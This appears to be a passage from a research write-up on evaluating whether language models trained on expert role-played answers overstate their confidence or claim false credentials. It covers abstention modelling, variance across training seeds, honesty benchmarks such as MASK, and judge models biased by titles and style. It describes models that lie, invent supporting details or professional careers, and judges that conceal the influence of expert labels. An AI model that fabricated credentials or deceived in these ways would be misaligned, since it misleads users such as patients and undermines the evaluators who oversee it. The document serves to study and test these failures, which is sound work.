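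*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence in two ways. Models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. In a separate pass, each model was shown its answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The study also recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen option. Each measure helped predict whether the model would later decline the question, but stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Recording both would show whether training on expert answers changes the confidence a student model reports, its underlying probabilities, or both.

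The team took these measurements before offering the option to decline, because that option could itself affect confidence. They then modelled the chance of declining from confidence $c$ and the question's difficulty. Leaving out difficulty, the model is

$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 c)}}$$

and the student is equally likely to answer or decline at $c^* = -\beta_0/\beta_1$. Suppose the neutral copy has $\beta_0 = 4$ and $\beta_1 = -10$, so that it tends to decline below 40% confidence. If the prompt-removed copy has $\beta_0 = 2$ and the same $\beta_1$, it keeps answering down to 20%. It would give more bad answers even if its confidence were exactly as accurate as before. An expert role could plausibly teach this reluctance to say "I don't know", and the overconfidence gap wouldn't show it.

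Tests should score unanswerable questions separately. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that recognising them takes a different signal from recognising a probable mistake. A student might say "I don't know" when asked for a drug's dose but still diagnose a patient who has described no symptoms. Tests should also count refusals on safety grounds separately, as *I-CALM* (2026) does, because a student's refusal to discuss poisons doesn't show that it is uncertain about them.

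### Why one training run is not enough

Suppose the neutral copy makes credential claims in 0.5% of 2,000 answers and the prompt-removed copy in 2%, or 10 answers against 40. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.005 \times 0.995}{2000} + \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{2000}} \approx 0.0035$$

or 0.35 percentage points. The difference of 1.5 points is therefore about four standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

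But that calculation covers only the chance in which answers these two trained models gave. Training also involves chance, because the random seed sets things like the order of the examples. If the tester trained both copies again with different seeds, the rates might be different.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained the same model three times with different seeds. The results varied more between seeds than under any change to the data or method, which overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. The share of answers missing the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, although the model reasoned in Greek every time. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small model's harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

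Some measurements are much steadier across runs. Three runs of one method in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) had accuracies between 52.0% and 52.2% and AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.635. Nobody knows whether credential claims would be as steady.

Suppose the true rate of credential claims varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for the neutral copy and 1.2 for the prompt-removed copy. With $k$ runs of each, the standard error in percentage points becomes

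$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2 + 1.2^2 + 0.35^2}{k}}$$

With one run, the standard error is about 1.29 points, so the same difference of 1.5 points is little more than one standard error. With five runs, the standard error falls to about 0.57, and the difference is 2.6 standard errors. Asking one pair of models another 20,000 questions wouldn't have the same effect, because it would reduce only the 0.35 that comes from sampling questions.

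Five runs of each copy would mean training 25 models, which is practical at a small scale. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 legal questions in about 90 minutes on one workstation graphics processor. At that rate, 25 runs would take about 38 hours. Training on full-length answers would take longer than training on Demir's multiple-choice ones, and the preference training would add more time.

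### What existing tests could supply

Several existing tests could supply parts of the experiment. Their results so far are indirect evidence, because none compares student models trained on role-played answers with those trained on plain answers.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates lying from being wrong. The tester asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then puts it in a situation that encourages it to say otherwise. An answer that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's Code World Model was honest in about 45% of cases and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 88.3%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

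A high MASK score is weak evidence that a model doesn't overstate its authority. A student model that believes its wrong diagnosis passes MASK however sure it sounds. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of scenario, including fabricated statistics and disinformation but not false credentials.

MASK also checks only one claim per scenario. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a case about a church with a rodent problem. The model did not lie about whether staff knew, which was the fact being scored, but it made up other details, including that the church was working with pest control. A student model could likewise answer honestly about a drug but invent patients it claims to have treated with it.

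MASK's method is still worth borrowing. The tester could ask a student directly whether it holds a medical licence, then have a worried patient ask it for advice and see whether it claims to hold one. Before running any such test on a newly trained student, the tester should check that the student can still follow the required format. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) had to exclude one fine-tuned model from a different deception test because the model struggled to follow that test's format.

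**BeHonest**, a 2024 benchmark by Chern and colleagues, covers self-knowledge, deception and consistency, according to Diep. One task gives the user an identity and checks whether the model agrees with that user's opinion. This could reveal whether a student model defers to doctors, but not whether it responds as if it were a doctor.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) presents MedAbstain, a test that alters medical exam questions by removing a key detail, adding an option to abstain, or both. Adding the option raised the models' uncertainty far more than removing the detail did. This suggests that a student's willingness to decline depends heavily on whether the test offers that option. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. The models answered with a single letter, so the test can't show whether a model adopts an assured tone or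 invents a career for itself.

*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) uses cases closer to clinical practice, based on scoring systems such as one that adds a point each for heart failure, hypertension and an age of at least 75. Testers can use the scoring rules to work out whether a missing fact would change the decision. A student model, like a good doctor, shouldn't decline a case just because it is incomplete.

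**Legal tests.** Demir used 5,314 passages from US court opinions and asked models what an earlier case had decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right option with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose a wrong option 37.8% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 81.1%. All three wrongly declined fewer than 5% of the questions that had a right option. A student that overstated its authority would probably do badly here, but so do models with no known expert training, so the student's results need to be compared with the neutral copy's.

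The test can also show what a student learns from its teacher. Demir trained a Qwen model to match the probabilities of Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. After training, the student chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the altered questions, and Jev did so on 30.1%. The student wrongly declined 24.6% of the unaltered questions, down from 58.1% before training, and Jev wrongly declined 26.2%. These similar rates suggest that students can learn from a teacher when to decline, though Demir trained each version only once.

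*Beyond Case Law* (2026) counts correct, wrong and declined answers to questions about statutes. GPT-4o declined 72.1% of the time when it received only part of the relevant law, so that declining was correct. When it received all of the relevant law, declining was a mistake. A single abstention rate would combine correct and mistaken abstentions.

None of these tests covers credential claims made in passing. The tester would have to write a set of everyday questions that a professional might answer from experience, such as how long a sprained ankle takes to heal, and a second set in which the user asks directly whether the model is qualified. The tester would then look for phrases like "in my practice" in answers to the first set and made-up licence numbers in answers to the second.

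### Judges that respond to titles and style

A tester with thousands of answers will probably use another model as a judge, and claims of expertise may bias that judge. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested how titles affect models' answers to exam questions by adding a line after each question saying that a person with a certain title thought the answer was, for example, B. Without such a line, an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. With the physician's endorsement, the model's probabilities also became more concentrated on one option.

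The results were less clear for some of the other ten models. Phi-4 scored only 27.2% on the same questions without an endorsement, hardly better than guessing, so reading its answer from the probabilities of four letters may not have worked. The models were also answering questions rather than judging answers.

Deleting "As a physicist" before the judge reads an answer may not be enough to hide the expert persona, because style and titles seem to share an internal signal. The same team compared a model's internal activity on answers in a professor's style and in a school pupil's, with no titles attached. Subtracting the difference from the model's activity as it ran made it less likely to follow an expert's wrong endorsement.

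Lee (2026) found a similar result for age in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* DeepSeek V4 attributed a teenager's formal, hedged paragraph to an adult in 38 of 42 trials, while Claude Fable 5 attributed it correctly in 33 of 36. Lee used only three texts, but a judge that uses style to guess who wrote an answer could also guess that the writer is a doctor.

Expert labels also affect judge models. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of answers and swapped them. Their six judge models tended to prefer answers labelled as an expert's over another person's, and a person's over a model's. The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations, so reading the explanations wouldn't reveal the labels' effect. In an example in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed for itself that a database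 transfer had worked, but still failed it because of a false "expert" note.

Formatting can have a similar effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose the version with headings and bullet points 73% to 97% of the time when the content was the same. Two people reading the same 30 pairs chose it 57% of the time on average.

The tester can avoid much of this by not asking a judge which answer is better. Instead, the tester can check accuracy against known answers and have the judge copy out any phrase that claims a credential, so that a person can check it. If the test needs a quality score, the tester can give the judge two versions of the same answer, one in plain language and one in an expert's style, and measure how much the score changes.

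A judge's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of answers, it will produce about 20 false positives in 2,000 answers, twice the 10 real credential claims in the neutral copy. If it makes more mistakes on expert wording, it could create a difference between two copies that make equally few claims. A person should read every flagged answer, which might be about 90 across the two copies, and a random sample of each copy's unflagged answers.

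### When the parts of an answer disagree

A student model's wording can sound more confident than the confidence figure it gives. The overconfidence gap uses only the figure, but a reader may remember only a word like "definitely". The tester should remove the figure, score how confident the wording sounds, and report how often that score disagrees with the figure.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt for rating how assertive a statement is, from 0 to 1, but the prompt gives the maximum score to an answer that avoids the question. This scoring would make a student that had learned to say "I don't know" appear more certain, so the tester has to remove declined answers first.

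Turning hedging words into fixed probabilities is also unreliable. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a claim by how consistently it repeated the claim in other attempts, then averaged that confidence for each hedging phrase. For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. "Probably" may therefore reflect a different level of confidence in a student's medical answers than in its legal ones. Comparing the copies' wording on the same questions is safer than comparing one copy's wording across professions.

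An answer can also disclose that it comes from an AI and still include an invented biography, as in "I'm an AI, but in my twenty years of practice I've seen this often". Diep's judge would count that answer as disclosing, so the tester should record disclosure and credential claims separately for every answer. Suppose two copies each disclose in 60% of answers, but one adds a made-up career to a quarter of those disclosures. That copy gives a false account of its experience in at least 15% of its answers, which a comparison of disclosure rates would miss.
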